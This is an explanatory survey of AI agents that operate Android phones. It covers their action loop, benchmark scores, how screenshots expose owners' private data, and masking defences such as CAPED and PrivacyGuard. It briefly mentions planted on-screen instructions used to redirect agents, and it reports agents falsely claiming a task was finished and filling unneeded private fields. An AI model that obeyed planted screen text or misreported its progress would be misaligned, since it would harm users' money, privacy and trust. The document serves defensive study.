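# Safety of AI Agents That Operate Phones: Personal Data, Payments, Accounts and Sandboxes

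## How an AI agent sees and operates a phone

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by operating a phone's ordinary screen interface. The user asks in plain words for something, such as a ride to the airport, and the agent opens the app, reads the screen, and taps, swipes and types until the car is on its way. At each step, a multimodal large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text and images, takes in a picture of the screen and returns the next action. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, which people install as an Android app, and explains that it works through the screen because most phone apps offer no programmable interface through which other software could order the ride directly.

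The method therefore works with almost any app. For the same reason, an agent with unrestricted access to a phone can read the owner's private messages, spend their money and change their accounts.

### The observe-and-act loop

Suppose the owner asks for the cheapest ride to the airport. The agent captures the screen, which shows the phone's home page, and sends the picture to the model with the request. The model returns one action, which is to open the ride app. Software on the phone carries it out, the app loads, and the agent captures the screen again. The screen now shows a map with a box marked "Where to?", so the agent taps the box. It then types "airport", picks a terminal from the suggestions and selects the lowest fare. So far the owner has spent nothing. The tap on "Confirm ride" is the committing action, the single tap or entry that has a real consequence. The next screenshot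 shows a driver's name, and the agent reports that it has finished.

Alibaba's MAI-UI Team puts each step into a formula in its *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026). At step $t$ the model receives the instruction $I$, the current observation $o_t$ and the history $h_t$ of earlier observations and actions. It returns some reasoning $r_t$ and an action $a_t$:

$$(r_t, a_t) = \pi_\theta(I, o_t, h_t)$$

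The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model with its trained parameters $\theta$. The model receives the owner's request together with any text on the screen, and an outsider who can put text on the screen can exploit this.

Qwen-UI-Agent has a small set of possible actions. It can click at a pair of coordinates, long-press, drag, type, open an app, press a system button such as "back", and wait. It can also ask the user a question, which its developers intend for getting missing information and for confirmation before payments. Sometimes it issues several actions in one batch, which saves time, but the phone carries out the whole batch before the model sees the result of any action.

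An observation is usually a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is a structured list of on-screen elements and their labels that the phone provides for screen readers, which read the display aloud to blind users. The tree's entry for the "Confirm ride" button gives its text, type and position, and notes that it accepts taps. *MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by drawing a numbered tag on every element of the screenshot that accepts input, so that its model can return "tap element 14" instead of estimating coordinates.

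Estimating coordinates from a picture is difficult. When Ying and colleagues had a model locate the elements of 14 device screens from screenshots alone, its tap point fell inside the right element only 26.4% of the time. The tree can also be incomplete. Games, custom-drawn screens and web pages embedded in apps often supply no usable entries, and Coati's own floating control panel once caused Android to mark nearly everything beneath it as invisible, leaving 2 of 63 entries. According to *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), screenshots remain the main input because they work in every app and show what the user sees.

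The model usually runs on a remote server. According to Cen and colleagues, the reasoning often needs more computing power than a phone has, so screenshots go to a cloud provider, which may by default keep them in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. An agent can be installed on the phone and still send its screenshots out, as Coati does. At one screenshot per step, an agent sends about fourteen screenshots during a fourteen-step task, each showing everything on the screen at the time.

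After each action, many agents compare the new screen with the result they expected. They need this check because a success signal from Android means only that the system accepted the operation. The ride app may not have responded to the tap, or a pop-up may have intercepted it.

### How a tap reaches an app

The model outputs only text, so other software has to turn that text into a touch. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Assistants to Adversaries*, analyzed nine phone agents to see how they do this. The agents used three methods, which differ a good deal in what they let them do.

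An agent that the owner installs like any other app normally relies on an accessibility service. Android Developers' *AccessibilityService* reference page describes a program that runs in the background, is notified when a button is pressed or the focus moves, and can ask to read the contents of the active window. Google intends these services only to help people with disabilities. Once the owner turns one on, it can read the interface tree of the app in front and tap, scroll and type there, but it cannot access another app's private files.

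Google bars apps in its Play store from using the accessibility interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions", though it permits automation that follows a fixed script written by a human. When Google (2025) tightened the wording, effective 28 January 2026, it warned that such apps can change settings without permission, bypass Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. Ying and colleagues therefore distribute Coati as source code for direct installation, which the store's rule does not cover.

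Most research agents instead use the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool that lets a connected computer send commands to a phone with debugging switched on. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent types a WeChat message to a contact named John with a one-line command. The same connection returns screenshots and the layout of the screen. An agent that also has root access (full administrator rights) can bypass the screen and write directly to an app's private database. Ying and colleagues found that several successes reported by other developers came about this way. *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu* (Legouge, 2026) describes Artemis, a Google project that lets outside agents such as Claude and Codex operate a real Android phone.

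Phone manufacturers, unlike other developers, can give their own assistants system-level permission. These assistants, such as Honor's YOYO, can call the operating system's input functions directly, without the accessibility framework. Wu and colleagues note that touches made this way closely resemble a real user's. Google's screen automation for its Gemini assistant, in preview since February 2026, is also part of the platform.

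An agent can use some apps without tapping the screen. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) presents AppFunctions, a Google system in which an app's developer declares functions that an agent may call. When a user asks for pictures of their cat, for example, the agent calls a function in Samsung's photo gallery and receives the photos as data. Because the developer chooses what to expose, this gives much tighter control than letting the agent operate the screen freely. Many apps have no such integration, so Google is building screen automation to cover them.

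### Why a phone exposes more than a browser tab

Web agents have similar abilities, but Cen and colleagues point out that they are confined to the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the machine. A phone agent moves between messages, system settings and a bank's app in a single task.

Phone apps also tend to stay signed in, so the agent can book a ride without entering a password, using the name, home address and payment card already saved in the ride app. Much of the agents' usefulness comes from this access. McCullough advertises Gemini's ability to reorder groceries "using the context already available from your apps".

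Banks and shops often require a one-time code for sensitive steps, assuming that only someone holding the phone can read it. But an agent that reads the phone's screen can also see the code if it appears in a notification, even without permission to read text messages. Google lets an app request that permission only if it is the default handler for messages, calls or assistance.

An app also cannot easily detect whether a person or an agent is tapping. Ying and colleagues found that accessibility gestures lack a touch source, the label that identifies what kind of device produced a touch, and that some lists ignored Coati's taps for that reason. Coati then triggered the list item's click function directly. An app that refused all input from the accessibility interface would also block disabled people whose assistive software relies on it, and would still accept touches from a manufacturer's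 own assistant.

### Mistakes, harmful requests and outsiders

Harm can come from the agent's own mistakes, from a user who asks for something harmful, or from an outsider who manipulates the agent.

Mistakes are the most ordinary case. In one of Ying and colleagues' phone tests, an agent asked to order three copies of an item left the counter at two, filled in the rest of the form and chose "Submit order". A check just before the order was submitted caught the error. In another run, the agent had to hide six sold listings but hid only one and claimed to be done, because the other five were further down the page. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) classify an agent's first error in a task as stagnation (repeating an action that has already failed), wrong direction or faulty execution. In the ride app, for example, an agent might repeatedly tap a dead button, start booking a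 ride to the wrong terminal, or miss the fare it meant to select. Wrong direction is the hardest to repair because the agent must first recognise that its whole approach is mistaken. A mistake can also leave a side effect, which is a change to the phone or an account that the task did not call for, such as a new default address in the ride app.

An agent may carry out a harmful request perfectly, and a more capable agent makes this problem worse. For example, someone could have it send cars to an ex-partner's door all night or go through the messages on someone else's phone.

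An outside attacker needs a way to put content on the screen. Wu and colleagues assume the attacker controls a harmless-looking app on the victim's phone, possibly with permission to draw over other apps. At least some of their attacks worked on each of the nine agents they tested. An attacker may also use a planted instruction, which is text or an image placed on the screen to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. For example, a message that arrives while the ride app is open could contain one.

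A defence against one kind of harm can be useless against another. Comparing each action with the user's request would catch the order for two copies but not the cars sent to the ex-partner, because the user asked for those. Asking the user to confirm can stop an outsider's payment, but it doesn't help when the user intends the harm.

### How capable the agents are

The standard benchmark for phone agents is AndroidWorld, from Google Research. It has 116 tasks in 20 apps, such as creating a playlist or taking a photo, and runs on an emulator, which is software that runs the real Android system on a computer. The tasks average about 14 steps, and their details vary from run to run. A program scores each attempt by checking the final state of the app, for example by querying its database, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent reports. People complete 80% of the tasks.

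By October 2026, the top seven entries on the public leaderboard had scored between 97.4% and 100%, according to Ying and colleagues' survey of it. UI-TARS, a well-known model from 2025, had scored 46.6%.

Agents score lower under tighter conditions. In November 2026 Ying and colleagues ran several agents on the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the benchmark's official step limit, about ten steps for a simple task. Coati completed 86.5% of the tasks and Artemis 77.6%, while two other open-source agents, FinalRun and Midscene, each completed about 59%. Midscene's *AndroidWorld Benchmark Report* gives 93.1% for a run with Gemini 3.5 Flash and a limit of 120 replanning cycles. Ying and colleagues attribute most of the competing agents' failures to running out of steps, not to wrong decisions. For judging safety, results with a generous step limit are probably the better guide, because an agent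 that needs many steps will still reach the payment button.

Even a good agent can wrongly conclude that it has finished a task. In the same tests, 5.4% of the completions that Coati declared were false, compared with 8.0% when its verification was turned off. Some of these errors don't show on the screen. For example, a camera's viewfinder looks the same before and after a photo.

An agent that scores high on AndroidWorld's apps may do poorly in others. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) moved tasks from the benchmark into other apps of the same type. For contacts, average success across the models was 84.6% in Google's own app and 9.0% in one alternative, though each figure is based on only six runs per model. Test conditions also make agents look more capable than they are. *AndroidReality* (2026) points out that developers mostly build and test agents on clean, stable screens, without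 the interruptions of daily use.

Results from real phones are nonetheless strong. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* reports that its agent had a success rate of 92.2% on more than 400 tasks in over 100 real apps, compared with 84.7% to 88.7% for four leading general-purpose models. The agent also scored 97.5% on AndroidDaily, another real-phone test. Alibaba's team had found that models that did well in simulation often failed on real phones, so it trained this one partly on more than 100 physical phones, using a setup that let a person take over at login, payment and permission screens.

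## What screenshots reveal about the phone's owner

A phone agent sends its model a screenshot at every step, so it can expose private information even when it makes no mistakes and nobody attacks the phone. Suppose a friend texts about her divorce while the agent is booking a ride to the airport. The notification appears over the map, and the next screenshot includes it along with the status bar and the saved addresses that the ride app suggests. If the agent started from the home screen, an earlier screenshot showed the icons of the owner's other apps. *CAPED* (2026), a proposal for filtering screenshots, calls private content that the task does not need "incidental visual privacy exposure."

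Some of that content belongs to other people. The friend and the people in the owner's contact list and group chats have not agreed to let the agent see it.

How much of the phone an agent's screenshots capture depends on where the agent works. Google's Gemini, for example, runs a ride app in a virtual window, a separate display on the phone that the owner can watch or ignore. Li's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* reports that Gemini cannot reach the rest of the device from this window, but that Google processes whatever the window shows in the cloud. This probably keeps a friend's text message out of the screenshots, but they can still include anything the ride app displays, such as past trips and a home address.

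### What Google keeps

Gemini's screen automation is a useful case because Google documents what happens to the screenshots and more people are getting access to the feature. Singh (2026) notes in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* that it recently reached the Pixel 10 in more regions.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that the screenshots can include "any info visible in the app". If the owner has the "Keep activity" setting on, trained reviewers look at screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services. Google says reviewers see only a subset of chats, so most screenshots probably never reach a person.

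The notice gives no separate retention period for automation screenshots. Under the general rules, Google deletes saved activity after 18 months unless the owner chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. It keeps human-reviewed data for up to three years, even if the owner deletes their activity. With "Keep activity" off, Google holds new chats for 72 hours and does not train its models on them unless the owner sends feedback. Human reviewers may still help check those chats for abuse.

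Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it passes them to outside reviewers. This protects screenshots less than most data, because a screenshot of a ride app can itself show the owner's name and address. Google is more cautious with Gemini Live, its voice-conversation feature, where it uses shared screens to improve its services only if the user opts in.

Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* advises owners not to use automation for tasks involving sensitive information, and to take over and type passwords or card details into the app themselves. The advice about passwords is easy to follow, but avoiding sensitive tasks is harder because an owner who asks for a ride can't know every screen the agent will pass through.

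### Facts on the screen and facts inferred from it

Anyone with the screenshots can read some facts directly, such as a phone number on a profile page, and infer others by combining screens that look harmless. An alarm set for 5 a.m., a cart full of discount groceries and the icon of a hospital's shift-planning app together suggest that the owner is a low-paid hospital worker, although none of these screens shows their job or income.

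Cen and colleagues built PriMobiBench to measure both. They assume that the model provider, or someone else with access to its stored data, is looking at the screenshots. This adversary cannot change what the agent does or put anything on the screen, so the test covers what ordinary tasks reveal. It measures what a provider could learn and is not evidence that any provider does this. Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads.

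The researchers invented 50 people and gave each 25 attributes, covering identifiers, social attributes, behaviour and preferences, health, and finances. They drew six core attributes, including occupation, income level and medical profile, from short fixed lists. A language model then filled in the rest so that each profile made sense.

Next, an agent carried out set tasks in 16 Android apps, such as finding the highest-rated restaurant nearby in Uber Eats and ordering its top dish. Each run produced 11.4 screenshots on average. The researchers placed about seven to ten pieces of information from one person's profile into each run, totaling 2,960 items in 320 runs. They entered about two thirds of these through the phone itself, for example by filling in a form before the agent started. Where they couldn't control the content, as with an app's recommendations, they used an image generator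 to add the item to the screenshot.

Cen and colleagues then gave the screenshots to five models and scored them on two tasks. In the extraction task, the model listed the private information on each screenshot. Its score was the share of planted items it found, with no penalty for false claims. In the profiling task, the model used what it had found to fill in a list of attributes, and its score was the share it got right. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, and agreed with human annotators in 98.5% of 400 checked cases.

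| Model | Planted items extracted | Profile attributes correct | Explicit attributes correct | Inferred attributes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.8% | 40.1% | 58.9% | 25.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 65.2% | 47.6% | 62.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.4% | 56.2% | 81.7% | 37.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 70.7% | 60.3% | 76.2% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 59.1% |

The extraction figures in the table are the undefended baseline from the researchers' later masking experiment. Their main results give lower figures, such as 74.7% for GPT-5-mini, but the higher set looks more reliable. An overall rate can't be lower than both of its parts, yet the main results put GLM-4.5V's overall extraction at 63.4%, below its rates for both explicit facts (79.7%) and inferred ones (63.9%).

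The stronger models have the largest advantage on attributes that must be inferred. GPT-5-mini got more than twice as many of these right as the smallest model, but its lead on explicit attributes was much narrower. All five models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so a current model would probably infer more.

Results also depend on how much effort goes into building the profile. GPT-5-mini reached 71.2% when it refined the profile over several rounds, but only 41.7% when simply asked to describe the user.

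### What leaked most

Models recovered identifiers most reliably. GPT-5-mini recovered names, genders, phone numbers and email addresses 87% to 93% of the time, and payment cards and income level 82% to 88% of the time. The best models recovered social attributes such as occupation and marital status 62% to 67% of the time. Recovery rates for health conditions were 73% to 90% when there was a clear visual cue and 20% to 54% when there wasn't. Behaviour and preferences were the hardest to recover, with most models below 50%.

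Models extracted information most easily from app icons, profile pages and contact lists. They had more trouble with the status bar, photo thumbnails, advertisements and user avatars. When Cen and colleagues traced GPT-5-mini's conclusions back to the screens they came from, they found that its inferences about a person's interests, shopping habits, occupation and income relied heavily on app icons, contacts, order records and search history, and less on notifications. A provider may therefore learn more about the owner from the icons on the home screen than from an obvious intrusion such as reading the friend's text about her divorce.

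People are not good at spotting what models can infer about a phone's owner from screenshots. Sixteen participants viewed screenshots from agent runs and rated the risk for each kind of information. They rated 13 of the 16 unaltered sessions as high risk overall. But in 32% of the cases where they rated an attribute as low risk or were unsure, the models had inferred it correctly. Participants most often missed interests and occupation.

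### Profiles that build up and change

An agent that its owner uses every day produces many runs of screenshots. Cen and colleagues had models build a profile five times from the same run, with their earlier answers in view. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 33.7% to 52.3%, and GPT-5-mini's rose by 8.2 percentage points. These gains came from repeated attempts at the same evidence. Another test imitated daily use better by joining runs from different apps as if they came from one person. The profiles became more complete with each app added.

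The researchers also tested whether screenshots still reveal a person's profile after their habits change. They gave each of the 50 invented people four tasks in sequence and changed about three behaviours or preferences before each new task. GPT-5-mini, which started afresh each time, recovered 71.4% of the current profile on average and 68.3% of the 451 changed attributes, with out-of-date answers counted as wrong. Changing habits therefore offers little protection if the new habits show on the screen, as they always did here because the researchers chose tasks whose screens would display the changes.

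The 71.4% figure is odd because it amounts to about 18 of 25 attributes from a single task, while runs in the main dataset contained only seven to ten planted items. Either these screens contained much more information than usual or the model could guess some attributes from others.

### How far invented people stand in for real ones

Synthetic profiles are generally vulnerable to this kind of guessing. A language model filled in each person's details so that income fitted occupation and habits fitted interests, and another language model may have learned the same patterns. Real owners fit these patterns less neatly because they buy presents for other people, lend their phones to their children and keep apps they haven't opened in years.

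Cen and colleagues also guaranteed that there was something to find by planting evidence in the invented data, and then gave the model a list of attributes to fill in. The profiling rate of about 70% is probably best read as a share of the attributes for which a run offered some evidence. It doesn't mean that a provider could learn 70% of everything about a person from one ride.

Other choices make the results lower than they would be in real use. The researchers removed failed actions, accidental taps and unexpected pop-ups, all of which would expose more screens. Their runs were also short compared with months of daily errands.

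GPT-5-mini found 82.9% of the planted items entered through the phone and 81.7% of those painted into the screenshots, so visual artefacts from the planting do not explain its success. On unmodified screenshots that people had labelled by hand, it extracted 81.2% of the private information and got 72.4% of the profile right. On iPhone screenshots, the figures were 78.6% and 65.2%. The direct leakage of names, numbers and addresses therefore seems well established. The rate at which models can profile real people over long periods is much less certain, and measuring it would require real people's screenshots, which raises the same privacy problem.

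### Whether agents notice private content

An agent that recognised private content on a screen could warn the phone's owner or avoid that screen. *Mind the Third Eye!* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents recognise such content, using SAPA-Bench, a set of 7,138 scenarios from 50 English-language apps. Each scenario pairs one screenshot with a user's instruction, such as a request to enter a password and log in. GPT-4o selected the screenshots from about 80,000 and drafted the instructions and labels, which seven trained annotators then checked.

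The researchers asked seven models whether each scenario involved private information, whether it was in the screenshot or the instruction, what type it was and how sensitive. They also scored whether each model gave a suitable warning before acting.

GPT-4o flagged 80.2% of the scenarios and Gemini 2.0 Flash 75.6%, while four of the five open models flagged between 28% and 36%. Sensitivity made a large difference for some models. Gemini flagged 90.8% of highly sensitive scenarios, such as those showing account credentials, but only 55.9% of the least sensitive ones, such as those showing browsing history or items in a cart. Missing the less sensitive scenarios is a problem because profiling relies on those minor traces.

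The models did worse on the detailed questions. The best scores were 45.1% for locating the private information, 31.7% for identifying its sensitivity and 35.1% for naming its type.

The flagging rates are flawed because every scenario in SAPA-Bench is private, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. The fifth open model, LLaVA-NeXT, may have come close to flagging everything. It flagged 79.7% of scenarios, at nearly the same rate for every level of sensitivity, but named the right type of information only 2.6% of the time.

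### Why recognition is not protection

A model that can recognise private information doesn't always warn the phone's owner about it. In SAPA-Bench, GPT-4o and Gemini could identify most of the scenarios as private when asked, but they gave a suitable warning in only 15.6% and 18.8% of scenarios when the prompt contained no hint about privacy. An explicit hint raised these figures to 55.0% and 67.1%. Some of the missing warnings would have been a nuisance, since an owner who tells an agent to enter a password already knows that it is sensitive. But the size of the increase suggests that the models were able to give many suitable warnings that they didn't give without a hint.

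More recent models have a similar gap even when they are given explicit rules. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, told five models which of a user's details they could use freely and which required permission. The models then filled in forms in ten working imitations of real apps, which contained invented data and recorded everything the agent typed, even if it never submitted the form. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 82.8% of the tasks, but completed only 47.2% of them with an acceptable privacy score. Qwen 3.5 Plus had the best result on that combined measure, at 47.6%.

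The most persistent failure was filling in optional boxes, such as a date of birth that the booking didn't need. The agent already had the information and only had to leave the box empty, with no trick to detect. Tang and colleagues attribute the failure to a bias towards completing things.

But a warning or an empty box doesn't keep information out of a screenshot. Software has to find and cover each private item before the picture leaves the phone, without hiding what the agent needs. In the ride app, it should hide the friend's text but leave the destination visible.

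*GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, find private information in screenshots from real agent runs. On Android, the models judged correctly whether a screen contained anything private 89.0% of the time on average. They located only 52.9% of the individual items, and they also got the type, level of risk and relevance to the task right for just 8.8% of items. The location test is somewhat strict, since a box drawn much too large counts as a miss even though it would hide the text.

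A provider can learn a phone number from a single screenshot, so a defence has to hide the number every time it appears in a run. If a model finds an item on 52.9% of the screens that show it, and its misses are independent, it will hide a number that appears on three screens every time in only about 15% of runs.

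## Hiding personal data before screenshots leave the phone

A filter that runs on the phone can cover or replace the private items in each screenshot before the agent uploads it. The provider never receives the hidden items, so the owner doesn't have to rely on the provider's rules for storing and reviewing them.

Hiding personal data is difficult mainly because a task often needs some of it. *CAPED* uses the example of a request to send a beach photo to Bob. The agent has to find Bob's name and the photo, which are both private, but it doesn't need the other people in the chat list or the other pictures in the gallery, which are just as private. A filter that hides every name and photo makes the task impossible, because the agent opens a chat by tapping a name and picks a photo by tapping its thumbnail.

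Wang and colleagues tested whether models can plan around such gaps. They gave seven models recorded screenshots in which black boxes, mosaics, random squares or replacement text hid the private areas. GPT-5 scored how closely each plan matched the one the same model had made from the original screenshot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed closest to its original plans, and its Android score fell just short of the researchers' pass mark of 3 out of 4. But a similar plan doesn't guarantee that an agent can complete the task. According to *CAPED*, task success dropped sharply when Wang and colleagues ran their filter with a live agent, and it stayed low even when the filter left items the task needed visible.

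### How much masking costs

Cen and colleagues tried three ways of masking the screenshots they had used to measure profiling. Coarse masking covered private regions without first dividing the screen into elements. Element masking used a vision model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to divide each screenshot into buttons, icons and pieces of text, then blurred every private one. Filtered masking added a check for whether the agent needed each element, and blurred only the private elements it didn't need.

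| Masking | Fall in profiling success (five models) | Profile attributes GPT-5-mini got right | Fall in correct actions (four agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% | – |
| Coarse | 17–26% | 57.9% | 27–34% |
| Element | 35–58% | 45.1% | 15–20% |
| Filtered | 31–47% | 47.2% | 6–10% |

Coarse masking did worst on both privacy and usefulness, so finding the exact edges of each element helps with both. Cen and colleagues report that masking cut profiling by up to 58% with a performance loss of about 8%, but no single filter achieved both. The 58% comes from element masking against the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the 8% comes from filtered masking. Filtered masking cut profiling by about a third for most models, and GPT-5-mini still got nearly half of the profile right.

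The 8% is also a loss in single actions, which the researchers compared with the expected actions in a recorded run. The loss in finished tasks could be larger, because a fourteen-step task gives an agent fourteen chances to go wrong, although a live agent can sometimes recover from a wrong tap.

In the user study, filtered masking made participants feel safer. They rated 5 of 16 masked sessions as high risk, compared with 13 of 16 unmasked ones. But they often missed what models could infer, so their sense of risk may have fallen more than the actual risk did.

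The filter is too slow for everyday use. It took 19.7 seconds per screenshot on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, which would add more than four and a half minutes to a fourteen-step task.

### CAPED: deriving what the task needs

Before the agent starts, CAPED decides what the agent may see. A small language model on the phone turns the request into a list of entries, each with an app, a subject and the subject's type. For the beach photo, the entries might be "Gallery, beach photo, item" and "Messages, Bob, person". This step has to happen on the phone because the request contains Bob's name. The remote model receives a version of the request with a placeholder such as PERSON_1 in place of his name.

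At each step, CAPED identifies the open app and applies a default for that kind of screen. It hides nothing in settings and games, only images in galleries, maps and financial screens, and both text and images in chats, contact lists and health apps. Text recognition and an element detector then divide the screenshot into text, icons and images.

CAPED uncovers a hidden element only if it matches an entry for the open app. Text matches if it contains the subject or is close to it in meaning. For images, a vision model checks whether the cropped image shows the subject, in this case a beach. Everything else stays under a blue-grey cover, which preserves the layout. Placeholders replace names in the visible text.

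To test this, *CAPED* planted private facts in the apps used for 28 tasks. Nine tasks ran in mock apps, which are working imitations with invented data, ten in ordinary local apps, and nine in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos. A judge model, GPT-5.4, then looked through all the screenshots from each run for the planted facts. The weighted leakage score is

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

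The sums run over the planted facts that the task did not need. The weight $w_i$ is 3 for facts about health, money or legal matters, 2 for private messages and signs of pregnancy or parenthood, and 1 for identity, preferences and general clues. The value of $\lambda_i$ is 1 if the judge found the fact and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a run could reveal a medication, a private message and a shopping preference. If the judge found only the last two, the score would be (2 + 1) / (3 + 2 + 1), or 0.5.

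Average leakage fell from 0.766 with raw screenshots to 0.268 with CAPED. Replacing only names and other text left it at 0.752, because photos, avatars and product recommendations still revealed private facts. The averages include only runs in which the agent fully succeeded, so a filter could not score well by stopping the agent before it reached anything private. This matters because a version of CAPED without the list of task needs had a leakage of 0.028 but completed only 9 of the 28 tasks, compared with 25 for the full version and 24 for the unprotected agent.

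The average combines very different results from mock and real apps. Leakage fell from 1.000 to 0.217 in the mock apps, but only from 0.433 to 0.347 in Gmail, Drive and Photos. Nine tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the smaller fall is probably a better guide to what a phone owner would get today, because in real inboxes and photo grids the wanted item is closely surrounded by unwanted ones.

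CAPED reduced the agent's usefulness more clearly on AndroidWorld, where the same agent completed 77 of the 116 tasks without it and 64 with it. According to the CAPED paper, the filter had seldom covered a button the agent needed in the 19 tasks that failed only with it on. More often, the altered screenshots led the agent to take different actions or run out of steps. The test environment caused some of the failures.

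The design has two weaknesses. The prototype treats any screen it doesn't recognise as public, which keeps the agent working but exposes private content in unfamiliar apps. If the ride app were one of these, a friend's text about her divorce would probably reach the provider with at most her name replaced. Open-ended requests are also hard to protect. To find "my latest receipt", the agent has to browse, so CAPED exposes much more of the app.

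### PrivacyGuard: using a value without seeing it

Covering an item doesn't help when the agent has to use it, for example to type a phone number into a form. But the model usually needs only the type of data (here, a phone number) and where to put it, not the digits themselves. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) therefore replaces private values with placeholders that only the phone can turn back into the originals.

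Suppose the owner asks the agent to book a ride for their aunt, who has sent her new phone number in a chat.

1. The agent opens the chat. Before the screenshot leaves the phone, PrivacyGuard finds the number, stores it in the phone's memory as PHONE#1 and paints that label over the digits.
2. The model reads a message that says "My new number is PHONE#1". It opens the ride app, taps the box for the passenger's number and returns the action "type PHONE#1".
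3. The phone checks that it issued PHONE#1 in this session and that the label stands for a phone number. It then types the real digits into the box.
4. The next screenshot would show those digits, so PrivacyGuard covers them with PHONE#1 again. The model can confirm that the right number is in the box without ever receiving it.

Covering the digits is hard because text recognition often splits a value across lines or boxes. If a filter misses one fragment, part of the value stays visible. PrivacyGuard rejoins neighbouring fragments, finds where the value begins and ends, and then erases all of it.

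The same value can also appear in different forms. A delivery address might appear as "350 5th Avenue, Apt. 24B, New York, NY" on one screen and as "5th Ave." and "Apt. 24B" on the next. Exact matching would give these unrelated placeholders, with nothing to show the model that they were the same place. PrivacyGuard divides an address into parts such as city, road and flat, and links two appearances if they share identifying parts and nothing conflicts. The model can then request a single part with a label such as ADDR#2.CITY. For names, PrivacyGuard compares family names, given names, aliases and titles. It links phone numbers only if they are identical in a standard format.

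Yuan and Li tested this linking on 7,800 versions of 240 invented addresses, which included abbreviations, missing parts and recognition errors. Their continuity score, which roughly measures how consistently versions of an address keep the same placeholder, rose from 0.04 with exact matching to 0.81 with linking. They did not run the same test on names or phone numbers.

PrivacyGuard can also link the wrong values, because it chooses the most recent when several stored values fit. It chose wrongly in 714 of 6,000 trials generated to test this rule. A wrong link could send a parcel to an old address, and the model would have trouble noticing because it sees only the placeholder.

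### How well the placeholders work

Yuan and Li measured leakage by having two models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash, try to recover private values from the altered requests and screenshots of invented five-turn sessions. With PrivacyGuard, the models at least partly recovered 21% to 22% of the English values and 12% to 14% of the Chinese ones. With the closest earlier placeholder system, they recovered 33% to 35% in English and 70% to 72% in Chinese.

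The placeholders reveal the type of each missing value, where it sits and when it appears again. When PrivacyGuard used placeholders instead of plain erasure, the two models could recover just under 3% of the values that erasure had hidden.

Yuan and Li also tested tasks that require a private value. An agent had to find a phone number, an address or part of an address in live WeChat chats and submit it using only its placeholder. The agent succeeded in 17 of 30 runs with Qwen and 20 of 30 with Gemini, compared with 8 and 7 when PrivacyGuard linked only exact repeats of a value. Most of the gain came from tasks involving parts of addresses, which the agent never completed with exact matching. For whole phone numbers and addresses, success rose from 8 to 11 of 12 runs with Qwen and from 7 to 8 with Gemini.

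On AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 tasks that are more ordinary, PrivacyGuard changed the scores of four models by between -3.6 and +2.2 percentage points. These differences could be due to chance. PrivacyGuard was also tested on a real phone from 2022, where the agent finished 14 of 16 tasks. It took about 1.4 seconds per upload, mostly for text recognition. CAPED added 2.3 seconds per step, but its developers ran the filter on a computer.

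PrivacyGuard looks more practical for values a program can recognise as text. It doesn't cover photos or recommendations, which caused most of the leakage in CAPED's tests, so an owner would probably want both kinds of protection.

### Running the model wholly or partly on the phone

An agent whose model runs entirely on the phone doesn't have to upload screenshots, but models small enough for a phone have been much less capable than larger ones. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) gives AndroidWorld scores of 49.1% for a version with 2 billion parameters and 76.7% for one with 235 billion. *OpenPhone* (2025) found that general models with 3 billion parameters fell well below a usable level. Small models have probably improved in the year or so since these results, as the leading agents have.

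Developers can instead divide the work between a small model on the phone and a large one in the cloud. MAI-UI's small model starts each task and checks every few steps whether it is making mistakes. If it is, and the task involves no sensitive data, the cloud model takes over. This keeps easy tasks private, but the weaker model gets no help with tasks that are both difficult and sensitive, such as using a confusing payment screen. The design also relies on the small model to recognise sensitive data.

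*CORE* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses both a small model on the phone and a cloud model at every step. The phone divides the accessibility tree into blocks. The small model suggests what the agent could do in each block, and the cloud model chooses among the suggestions without receiving the screen elements. The small model then ranks the blocks, and the phone uploads the most relevant one. If the cloud model can't choose an action from that block, the phone uploads another.

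On a set of 143 phone tasks, CORE uploaded 55.6% fewer elements than GPT-4o working alone, and its success rate was 69.2%, compared with 74.1% for GPT-4o. The best small model working alone completed 32.9% of the tasks. When CORE was limited to one block per step and could not request more, its success rate fell by nearly half, to 36.4%.

CORE uploaded 70.5% fewer sensitive elements on these tasks and 38.8% fewer on a harder set. On the harder set, it still uploaded 90 of 102 elements about finance and security, probably because payment tasks need them. It also made total model time about 1.5 to 1.7 times as long. The main system reads only the accessibility tree, so it can't protect an agent that relies on screenshots.

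Splitting the work between a model on the phone and one in the cloud protects privacy only if it changes what the phone uploads. In *GoClick* (2026), a model on the phone locates buttons, but the phone still sends the whole screenshot to a planner in the cloud. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes a stricter "High Privacy Mode", in which a local model reads the screen and the cloud model receives only its summaries. Those summaries may still contain private facts.

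### What masking cannot stop

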